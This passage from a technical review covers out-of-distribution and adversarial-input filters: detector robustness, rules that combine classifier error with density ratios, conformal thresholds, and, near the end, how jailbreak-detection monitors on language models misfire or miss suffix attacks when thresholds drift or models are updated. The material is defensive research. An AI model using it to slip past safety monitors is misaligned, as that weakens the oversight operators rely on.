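| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing (2018) | ImageNet | L2 norm 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
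| Rare pixel patterns (2017) | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | 76% | 30% |

Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. Tramèr adds that many of these detectors are simple statistical tests, and that simple defences such as denoising and compression had already failed to make classifiers robust.

For certified systems, theory and results agreed closely. The best certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images to changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and the best certified detector was robust on 37% to changes of up to 8/255. When these limits were doubled, the figures fell to 33% and 32%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system with unlimited computing time could improve its certificate by checking every possible altered image.

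The theorem applies only if the size of a change is measured by a true distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. Counting any single patch of a given size, such as a sticker, as a small change does not meet this condition. An attacker who covers one corner of an image and then the opposite corner has made two single-patch changes, but no single patch of that size turns the original into the result. Rewritten text has the same problem if a change counts as small whenever it preserves the meaning, since several such changes can add up to a different meaning. The number of changed words does satisfy the inequality, but a complete paraphrase would then count as a large change.

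### Robust classifiers and filters in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's audit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests all entries with the same strong attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. In 2022, the best comparable figure was 79% for changes of only up to 4/255, excluding models trained on extra data.

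Even so, the three most ambitious claims in the audit about per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 remain implausible. The claim for the Mahalanobis detector implies a classifier that is 81% accurate under attacks of size 10/255. The claims for the other two detectors imply 80% accuracy at 13/255 and 96% at 2/255. The CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists for such attacks are at most about 95.2% accurate, even without an attack.

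Filters are appealing partly because they leave the classifier unchanged, whereas robust training usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robustly trained models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design and found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 percentage points across 96 CIFAR-10 models and 8.5 points across 30 ImageNet models.

Three filters from late 2026, all by the same researchers, were tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the filter. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a filter that compares an image with 70 general text descriptions, such as animals, vehicles and scenes, and uses a small network trained to recognise the patterns of similarity that attacks produce. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.86 against adaptive attacks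 and between 0.90 and 0.999 against other attacks, including types it had not been trained on.

They also tested each of the four measures used in GeoDetect against attacks designed to evade it, and found AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.78. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues had reported that these measures detect adaptive attacks reliably. The two studies used different models and attacks, but the lower figures suggest that an attacker can keep an adversarial image's features close to those of ordinary images.

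Filters that read a classifier's inner layers stop working when an engineer replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem by adapting the filter to the new network. Without adaptation, a reused filter had an average AUROC of 0.299, which is worse than guessing. Adaptation raised this to 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a filter trained from scratch. All these figures come from adaptive attacks that always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the filter. An attacker could weight these goals differently, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for stronger tests.

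*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides the most informative results because it reports miss rates for several familiar filters under direct attack. The paper's own method uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives a low probability to the class the classifier chose. The table shows miss rates under per-pixel changes of up to 8/255, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

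| Filter | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The filters based on the trained classifier offered almost no protection once the attacker took them into account. The verifier did better because it was trained on adaptive attacks. Without that training, it missed 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The paper also introduced a way to make the training attacks imitate the classifier's normal internal activity, but this did not help detection. A verifier trained without it missed only 51.1% of attacks, though it was less accurate on unaltered images.

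When attacks were limited by their L2 norm instead, the verifier missed 95.6% of them on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on house numbers. It missed only 37.6% on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. As with adversarial training, protection against one kind of change did not reliably extend to another.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error rate was 7.0%, the false-alarm rate 5.6% and the miss rate 57.2%. By Tramèr's formula, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least about 30% at 8/255. This is believable, because robust classifiers already do far better at half that distance. But the best model in Bunzel's review labels 75.3% of images correctly at the full 8/255 without rejecting any, and is about as accurate on unaltered images as the classifier that the verifier protects. That model is a much larger network, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the filter, but it is still a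 good reason to consider a robust classifier first.

### Attacks on filters for unseen classes

An attacker can also start from an image of an unseen class. The image then only has to get past the filter, because any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by searching for barely visible changes, of up to 0.01 per pixel, that raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence in CIFAR-100 images. The table gives the AUROC of a confidence filter before and after the attack, and a lower limit on the AUROC under any attack of that size.

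| Training | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| Certified, easiest 80% of outside images | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Certified, all outside images | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Outlier exposure performed best of the methods when there was no attack, but worst under attack. It trains on outside images but not on slightly altered versions of them. ACET, which does train on altered versions, scored much higher under attack, though a stronger attack might lower its score. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some networks looked robust until tested with attacks developed on other networks.

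Their certified method calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take when every pixel may vary within the budget. Suppose a unit multiplies one input by 2 and another by −1, and these inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and its lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on each class's lead over every other class, and therefore on the confidence:

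highest confidence in class k ≤ 1 / Σ e^(−highest lead of k over class j),

where the sum includes k itself, with a lead of zero. Training then lowers this limit for a large collection of outside images.

Lowering the confidence limit for all the outside images reduced the AUROC without an attack to 0.700. Some of these images showed CIFAR-10 classes, and the network could not lower its confidence in those without also lowering its confidence in ordinary images. Applying the limit only to the 80% of outside images that were easiest to separate avoided much of this loss, but the guaranteed AUROC was then 0.423, worse than guessing.

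The method worked far better when the ordinary and outside images looked less alike. Its guaranteed AUROC was 0.981 for a house-number classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the outside set and changes of up to 0.03 per pixel.

These guarantees barely reduce accuracy. The certified CIFAR-10 networks in the table labelled 90.1% of ordinary images correctly, the same as the ordinary network. A classifier trained with similar calculations to keep its labels fixed when an attacker makes slightly smaller changes reached only 71.2%. The accuracies differ because the unseen-class guarantee restricts the network only around outside images. It therefore doesn't stop an attacker from altering a photograph of a dog until the classifier confidently calls it a cat.

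## Joining a filter to a calibrated classifier

For each input, the classifier estimates its chance of error if the input is from the training distribution, and the filter scores how strongly the input appears to come from outside it. Engineers usually apply a separate threshold to each number, but a rule that adds the two can do better if both are well estimated.

### Selective classification and Chow's rule

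In selective classification, the system computes a score for each input and declines to answer if the score is below a threshold.

Suppose at first that all inputs are ordinary, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs d. Answering input x costs 1 − a(x) on average, where a(x) is the chance that the answer is correct, so the system should decline when

1 − a(x) > d.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s. If the classifier is calibrated, answering inputs with confidence c has an average loss of 1 − c, so declining whenever 1 − c exceeds d is at least as good as any other policy that uses only the confidence. For the hospital that counts a wrong reading as ten times as bad as taking up a doctor's time, d is 0.1 and the confidence cutoff is 0.9.

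The Neyman-Pearson lemma leads to the same ranking. Among rules that keep a given share of the right answers, the one that lets through the fewest wrong answers ranks inputs by how likely they are among right answers divided by how likely they are among wrong ones. That ratio equals a(x) / (1 − a(x)) times a constant, so it puts inputs in the same order as a(x). In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) base new scores on this lemma and report that they consistently beat existing ones under covariate shift.

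A calibrated classifier may still rank its answers poorly by confidence. The classifier that gives confidence 0.8 to both sharp and blurred photographs is calibrated, but it cannot decline the blurred ones first. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking, which would put every right answer above every wrong one. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right on 80% of inputs could answer 80% of them without error, or 90% of them with 89% accuracy (0.8 / 0.9).

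On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the expected calibration error (ECE) of three networks but left this shortfall largely unchanged, because it barely alters how inputs rank by confidence. Ensembles reduced the shortfall most. Rabanser and Papernot also warn against histogram binning, which gives every input in a bin the same confidence and so erases the ranking within the bin.

Distances to the training examples can supply a different ranking. The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, is

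trust(x) = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

If an image lies 2 units from the training dogs and 6 from the cats, the answer "dog" gets a trust score of 3 and the answer "cat" gets 1/3. The score identified right and wrong answers better than confidence did on low- and medium-dimensional data, but high-dimensional data were harder. It also detects images from unseen classes poorly, because an image 200 units from the dogs and 600 from the cats still gets a score of 3 for "dog".

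### Filtering first and classifying second

When some inputs may come from unseen classes, engineers usually put a filter in front of the classifier. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, call this pipeline "reject or classify". Engineers often set the filter's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. The classifier then labels the inputs that pass, and the system may decline some of them because the classifier's confidence is low.

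They find three faults in the pipeline. The filter does not use the classifier's confidence, so it can reject inputs that are easy to classify. The system treats every rejection as certain, whether the suspicion score was just above the threshold or far above it. Suspicion scores are also not in the same units as the logits, so the system cannot weigh one against the other.

Researchers also tend to evaluate filters by the wrong measure. A detection test counts the rejection of an ordinary image as a false alarm, even if the classifier would have mislabelled that image. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) instead measure how well a score separates right answers from both wrong answers and inputs from unseen classes. They call the combined problem SCOD, short for selective classification in the presence of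 out-of-distribution data.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with each threshold set to accept 95% of the images the network classified correctly. The last column is an average over nine outside collections. SIRC, their own method, combines a softmax score with a feature score, which here is the residual that ViM also uses.

| Score | Wrong answers accepted | Unseen-class images accepted |
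|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, confidence and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

Energy and ViM are better than confidence at stopping images from unseen classes but much worse at stopping ordinary images that the network mislabels. Which filter lets through fewer errors therefore depends on the mix of images. The network mislabels 19% of ordinary images. If 1,000 ordinary images arrive with 100 from unseen classes, the confidence filter lets through about 142 errors and the energy filter about 168. If 1,000 images from unseen classes arrive instead of 100, the energy filter lets through fewer errors, about 486 compared with 532 for confidence. The second version of SIRC has the lowest total in both cases, about 133 and 403.

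### Adding the two risks

The best rule for the combined problem comes from Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*. The user chooses t, the smallest acceptable share of ordinary inputs to accept, and a weight α between 0 and 1. The aim is to minimise

(1 − α) × error rate on accepted ordinary inputs + α × miss rate.

Let r(x) be the chance that the classifier errs on x if x is ordinary, and g(x) the density ratio. The best system rejects x when

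r(x) + k × g(x) > λ, with k = αt / (1 − α),

where λ is the threshold at which a share t of ordinary inputs passes. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. The system should accept no more than the share t. If it accepted more, it could reject some inputs at random, which would lower the miss rate and leave the error rate among accepted inputs unchanged.
2. Accepting a group of inputs that makes up a share p of the ordinary distribution adds p × r / t to the error rate. It adds p × g to the miss rate, because the group is g times as common outside.
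3. The cost per unit of ordinary inputs accepted is therefore (1 − α) × r / t + α × g.
4. The cheapest way to reach the share t is to accept the inputs with the lowest such cost first. Multiplying the cost by t / (1 − α) gives r + k × g.

With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, k is 0.9. Suppose the threshold λ is 0.45. The table compares the combined rule with a system that uses separate thresholds, rejecting inputs with r above 0.3 or g above 0.6.

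| r | g | r + 0.9g | Combined rule | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Reject | Accept |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.418 | Accept | Reject |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.61 | Reject | Accept |

The combined rule rejects the second input despite the classifier's 95% confidence, because inputs like it are still half as common outside the training distribution as inside it. It accepts the third input, which has only 60% confidence, because that input almost certainly comes from the training distribution.

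No choice of separate thresholds for r and g can reproduce the combined rule's decisions. The combined rule accepts an input with r = 0.40 and g = 0.02, and another with r = 0.05 and g = 0.40, which scores 0.41. Separate thresholds loose enough to accept both would also accept an input with r = 0.40 and g = 0.40, which scores 0.76 and is rejected by the combined rule.

Calibration matters more here than in a filter that uses confidence alone, because that filter depends only on how confidence orders the inputs. The system estimates r as 1 minus the confidence. If the classifier is overconfident and every r is half what it should be, the system ranks inputs as if k were doubled, which gives the density ratio twice its proper weight.

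The weight α compares rates, which can hide how much weight a user is giving to each individual mistake. With α = 0.5, one percentage point of miss rate counts as much as one point of error rate. If 100 of 1,000 inputs come from unseen classes and the system accepts 810 of the other 900, a point of miss rate is one input and a point of error rate is 8.1 inputs. This setting therefore treats each missed unseen input as 8.1 times as bad as a misclassified ordinary input. Franc and colleagues see an advantage in a rule that does not depend on the share of unseen inputs, because that share is usually unknown and often changes.

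A user who does know that share, u, and considers all errors equally bad can apply Chow's rule to the total chance of error:

chance of error = ((1 − u) × r + u × g) / ((1 − u) + u × g).

Rejecting when this exceeds d is the same as rejecting when

r + (1 − d) × u / (1 − u) × g > d.

The rule again adds r to a multiple of g. For the hospital, with d = 0.1 and u = 0.1, it becomes r + 0.1g > 0.1. This rule now clearly rejects the input with r = 0.40, and the one with r = 0.05 and g = 0.5 is exactly on the threshold.

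### Methods that use only ordinary data

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived a rule of the same form a year before Franc and colleagues, in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. Their rule is for a user who limits the share of all inputs rejected. It reduces to Chow's rule when accepting unseen inputs carries no penalty, and to a pure density-ratio filter when ordinary mistakes carry no penalty.

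They also show how badly confidence can work on its own. Suppose an image has a 60% chance of being a fox, a 40% chance of being a dog and no chance of being a cat. A perfect cat-and-dog classifier, which must ignore the possibility of a fox, is 100% confident in "dog" but right only 40% of the time. For such images, higher confidence can indicate an unseen class.

In practice g is unknown, and the methods below differ in what they use in its place. In the table, v is a familiarity score computed from the features, higher for ordinary inputs, and a, b and k are constants.

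| Method | Data beyond the labelled training set | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| SIRC | None | (1 − confidence) × (1 + e^(−b(v − a))) |
| Black-box plug-in | None | (1 − confidence) + k / v |
| Unified uncertainty calibration | Held-out ordinary inputs | Probability of an extra "unseen" class |
| Loss-based plug-in | Unlabelled traffic and a few surely ordinary inputs | (1 − confidence) + k × estimated g |
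| POSCOD | Unlabelled traffic | (1 − confidence) + k × estimated g |

Xia and Bouganis set SIRC's constants from the ordinary data, with a three standard deviations below the average of v and b equal to 1 divided by the standard deviation. SIRC then multiplies an input's distance from full confidence by about 1.05 if its familiarity is average, and by about 21 if its familiarity is six standard deviations below average. An image that unfamiliar with a confidence of 0.99 is therefore as suspicious as an image of average familiarity with a confidence of 0.80.

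SIRC multiplies its two terms, so it can't reject an image whose confidence is exactly 1, however unfamiliar the image is. The black-box plug-in of Narasimhan and colleagues adds its terms instead, and would match the best rule if v were the true inverse of g. They compared the two methods on ImageNet by average loss over all rejection rates, counting a missed outside image as three times as bad as an ordinary mistake. Averaged over eight outside collections, the loss was 0.233 for confidence alone, 0.209 for SIRC with the residual and 0.208 for the plug-in with the residual. The plug-in was better than SIRC on five collections and worse on three.

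With a weaker familiarity score, the total size of the features, SIRC's average loss was 0.232. The plug-in's was 0.273, which is worse than using no familiarity score. SIRC relies mainly on confidence unless an input is very unfamiliar, so a poor score does it little harm, whereas the plug-in uses a sum, which gives a poor estimate of g the same weight as a good one.

### Why ordinary data are not enough

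Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from ordinary data is guaranteed to find a good combined rule when there are at least two different filters to choose from. This extends earlier results on detection alone.

Suppose, for example, that half of the ordinary photographs were taken indoors and half outdoors, that the classifier errs on 10% of each, and that the system has to accept half of the ordinary photographs. If all photographs of unseen classes were taken indoors, the best system accepts only outdoor photographs and has a miss rate of zero. If they were all taken outdoors, the best system accepts only indoor photographs. The ordinary data are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to decide which kind to accept. A method that accepts only one kind has a miss rate of 100% in one of the cases, and a method that accepts half of each kind has a miss rate of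 50% in both.

Unlabelled traffic can settle the question. If 10% of 1,000 incoming photographs show unseen classes and all of those are indoors, the traffic contains 550 indoor photographs and 450 outdoor ones. Compared with the training data, indoor photographs are 1.1 times as common and outdoor ones 0.9 times as common. In general,

traffic ratio = (1 − u) + u × g.

The lowest possible ratio is 1 − u, which occurs where g is zero. Here the lowest ratio is 0.9, so we can calculate, without labelling any photographs, that u is 0.1 and that g is (1.1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 2 for indoor photographs and zero for outdoor ones.

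POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, does this with real images. It trains a small model on the classifier's features to tell traffic from ordinary data, then converts the model's output into the traffic ratio. A standard two-way classifier can give ratios down to zero, so POSCOD adds a term for the lowest ratio and learns it along with the rest of the model. The loss-based plug-in of Narasimhan and colleagues estimates the lowest ratio by averaging the ratio over inputs known to be ordinary.

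The next table gives the combined cost (lower is better) for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with α = 0.5, averaged over all acceptance rates for ordinary inputs. Half of the images in the unlabelled traffic were out-of-distribution.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Plants | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 17.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| SIRC with residual | 17.5% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
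| Estimated g alone | 14.3% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| SIRC with estimated g | 14.3% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| POSCOD (sum) | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.5% |

The estimated density ratio is a worse score than confidence on four of the five collections, because it doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. Adding the ratio to the chance of such a mistake roughly halves the loss.

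Some of the sum's advantage over SIRC comes from SIRC's constants rather than its formula. In a separate experiment, Franc and colleagues estimated g from outside images labelled as such and chose both rules' constants on the test images. SIRC's cost on SSB-hard fell from 13.2% to 6.6%, close to the sum's 5.9%, and on NINCO SIRC did slightly better than the sum. An engineer couldn't choose constants this way in practice, but the sum has a formula for k.

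The comparison with confidence also favors POSCOD because its traffic contained outside images from the same collection as the test. Narasimhan and colleagues tried both matching and different collections, with CIFAR-100 as ordinary data. When the collections matched, the loss-based plug-in performed best on five of seven, even though only 10% of the traffic was from outside. When the outside images in the traffic came from a different collection than those in the test, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, and methods that used only ordinary data usually did best.

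Relying on unlabelled traffic can cause two further errors. First, if some images of unseen classes look exactly like ordinary ones, they raise the lowest traffic ratio, and the method underestimates u. Second, the method cannot distinguish a covariate shift from an unseen class. If customers start photographing their dogs indoors, the method treats the increase in indoor photographs as a sign of unseen classes and may reject dog photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

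### An extra class with a calibrated probability

Unified uncertainty calibration, proposed by Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, adds an "unseen" class to the classifier and computes its logit from the suspicion score. The engineer takes held-out ordinary inputs, relabels the 5% with the highest suspicion scores as "unseen", and fits a curve that converts the score into the logit. Softmax then divides the probability among the known classes and the "unseen" class.

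Suppose a classifier gives logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". If the logit for "unseen" is 3, the probabilities are about 0.705 for "cat", 0.035 for "dog" and 0.26 for "unseen", and the system answers "cat". If the logit for "unseen" is 5, its probability is about 0.72 and the system rejects the input. As in the combined rule, a high logit for a known class can outweigh a moderate logit for "unseen".

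The gains over the usual pipeline were modest. With a nearest-neighbour filter, the share of NINCO images that the system wrongly accepted fell from 73.3% to 68.2%, and the ECE, counting "unseen" as a class, fell from 0.351 to 0.310. On plants, the share accepted fell from 58.5% to 51.1%. The ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.065 on ordinary test images, but rose by 0.016 on corrupted images and by 0.029 on artistic pictures of known classes.

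The system learned to recognise the most unusual 5% of ordinary inputs, so its probability of "unseen" depends on that percentage. Relabelling 10% instead would have produced higher probabilities for the same images. Because the held-out set contains no unseen classes, it cannot be used to measure how often inputs given a probability of 0.26 in real traffic actually belong to an unseen class.

Mao and colleagues also avoid a hard cutoff by letting unusual camera images change the calibration temperature in their self-driving car. Adding a second score for steering and timing faults hardly improved calibration. Such faults soon pushed the car off its normal path, which made the camera images unusual anyway.

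### What remains after filtering

An imperfect filter leaves some unseen inputs in the traffic. If it accepts a share A of ordinary inputs and its miss rate is m, the unseen share among accepted inputs is

u′ = um / (um + (1 − u)A).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs come from unseen classes, and a filter accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and 60% of unseen ones. It accepts 855 ordinary inputs and 60 unseen ones, so u′, the unseen share of accepted inputs, is 60/915, or about 6.6%.

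If unseen and ordinary inputs have the same distribution of confidence, and passing the filter is independent of confidence, the filter raises the accuracy at confidence 0.9 from 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.934 = 0.84, by the mixture formula. Raising it to 0.89 would require a filter with a miss rate below 10%. In the earlier hospital example, where half of the unseen inputs but a fifth of the ordinary ones had a confidence of 0.9, the original filter would raise the accuracy at that confidence from 0.70 to 0.77.

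Whether an input passes the filter often depends on the classifier's confidence. A filter that rejects inputs with confidence below 0.7 accepts every input at 0.9, so accuracy at 0.9 stays at 0.81 even if the filter's overall miss rate is low. Energy scores also depend on the logits, so the unseen inputs that pass an energy-based filter may well be those with high confidence. A filter that uses information absent from the logits has a better chance of removing confident errors.

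### Recalibrating on accepted inputs

Filters also change the mix of ordinary inputs. In the camera example, half of the photographs at confidence 0.8 are sharp and half are blurred, and the classifier gets 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones right. If a filter rejects half of the blurred photographs, 100 sharp and 50 blurred ones remain out of every 200. The classifier gets on average 95 + 32.5 of these 150 right, an accuracy of 85%, so it was calibrated before filtering but is now underconfident.

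A filter can also make the classifier overconfident. If it misclassifies sharp photographs taken with a new lens as outside images, and so rejects half of all sharp photographs, accuracy at confidence 0.8 falls to 75%. Filters that use the features cause such calibration errors, as does the combined rule. A filter that uses only the confidence does not, because it accepts either all or none of the inputs at each confidence level.

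The remedy is to pass the held-out ordinary examples through the filter and refit the temperature on those it accepts. The system then needs two versions of the confidence. The combined rule should use the version calibrated on all ordinary inputs, because r describes an input before the system decides whether to accept it. Users should see the version calibrated on accepted inputs, which the engineer has to refit whenever the filter or its threshold changes.

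Even the refitted confidence is calibrated only for ordinary inputs. In the camera example it would be 0.85, but if 6.6% of the accepted inputs at that confidence came from unseen classes, the accuracy would be 0.85 × 0.934, or about 0.79. An engineer could report that lower number, but would need to estimate the share of traffic that comes from unseen classes and the filter's miss rate, and the held-out ordinary data cannot provide either estimate.

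## Setting a filter's threshold and keeping it valid in use

Engineers set a filter's threshold on a sample of ordinary inputs. Like a classifier's calibration, the false-alarm rate they aim for therefore holds only for inputs similar to the sample used to set it. If customers start writing longer messages or a hospital buys a new scanner, the scores of ordinary inputs can rise while the threshold stays the same.

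### From a sample of scores to a threshold

To get a false-alarm rate of 5%, an engineer scores a sample of ordinary inputs and sets the threshold at the 95% quantile, the value that 5% of the scores exceed. With 200 inputs, the threshold is the 190th score in ascending order, since ten scores are above it. The calculation uses no unwanted inputs, so it gives no information about the miss rate.

Conformal prediction turns this into a guarantee with a small correction. For n sample inputs and a target rate α, it sets the threshold at the score with rank

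k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

and rejects any input that scores higher. With 200 inputs and a target of 5%, k is 191. The guarantee requires a new ordinary input to be exchangeable with the sample, which means that every ordering of the 201 inputs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201 (ignoring ties). The filter rejects the input only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/201, just under 5%.

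This works for any score, even a useless one, and for any distribution of ordinary inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a rejection as a statistical test of whether the input is exchangeable with the calibration data. The calibration sample needs at least 19 inputs for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target, because k cannot exceed n.

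*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the guarantee limits only the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration samples an engineer might have drawn. An engineer sets the threshold from one sample and keeps it, and the true rate depends on that sample. With a 5% target, the standard deviation of the true rate across samples is about 1.5 percentage points for samples of 200 inputs and about 0.7 for samples of 1,000. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds with high probability for the particular sample drawn, at every threshold and for any detector.

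Such limits account for chance variation in the sample, but they do not cover live inputs from a different distribution, because those inputs are not exchangeable with the sample.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how far false-alarm rates shift in practice. They used four models and twelve families of attack to test four filters that detect jailbreaks from a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's representation at each layer with those of harmless and harmful reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect reads hidden states, and the fourth filter is a linear classifier, or probe, trained on the model's activations.

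They first set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. MTK's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. They then reset the thresholds using other ToxicChat prompts. The table gives the range across the four models, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families.

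| Filter | False alarms on real prompts, threshold from Dolly | Detection after resetting to 5% | Detection after resetting to 1% | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% | 0.912–0.962 |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% | 0.881–0.950 |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% | 0.786–0.947 |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% | 0.591–0.930 |

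Chance explains little of the increase. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with only 200 calibration prompts, exchangeable prompts could plausibly produce a measured rate of up to about 9%, and most of the results were higher. A larger sample of Dolly prompts would not have helped much, since thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat worked better. For MTK and the probe, part of the cause is that Dolly also supplied some of their harmless reference prompts. These filters therefore scored Dolly prompts as unusually safe, which put the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

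Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered detection, because the Dolly thresholds had caught many attacks only by flagging a large share of all prompts. The linear probe's average detection rate with those thresholds had been between 76.5% and 95.4%.

Detection differs widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. The SAA family adds a specially chosen suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.918, but at the reset 5% threshold it detected only 0.2% of these attacks. Both figures are possible if the attacks have very similar scores. For example, if 8.2% of ordinary prompts score higher than every attack and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 0.918, but a threshold that only 5% of ordinary prompts exceed catches no attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA increased from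 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

Such gaps appeared in 11 of the 16 combinations of filter and model, where at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. The attacks were published prompts that had not been adapted to the filters.

A filter that has been adjusted to catch one attack needs to be retested on all the others, because the adjustment can make it worse at detecting them. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered even the detection of SAA, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

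### When the model or the traffic changes

A threshold can also become outdated when users behave as before, because developers regularly replace the language model whose activations the probe reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds, set for a 1% false-alarm rate, fixed through 16 updates of public models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

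The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests. It depends only on how inputs rank. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33. An update that adds 1 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 9%.

An engineer who has kept the calibration prompts can repair the threshold without labeling new data, by running the prompts through the new model and recomputing the quantile. In the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report the result, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. They also tested an automatic check that estimates the new false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the stored prompts' scores. It flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.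 A check based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the harmful changes.

Testing a filter on stored prompts cannot detect a change in what users send. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With its thresholds set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of harmless questions about security. When the limit on the difficult set was 1%, the rates were 0.09% and 2.0%. With the same filter and threshold, a company whose customers are mostly security professionals would therefore see many more false alarms than one whose customers write web pages.

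### How many alarms are real

Even a threshold that holds exactly can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are usually rare. If a share u of the traffic consists of attacks, the filter detects a share D of them and its false-alarm rate is f, then

share of flagged inputs that are attacks = uD / (uD + (1 − u)f).

Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 attacks and the filter detects 90% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 900 attacks and 49,950 ordinary prompts, so under 2% of the flagged prompts are attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 9,990 ordinary prompts, and about 8% of the flagged prompts are attacks. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

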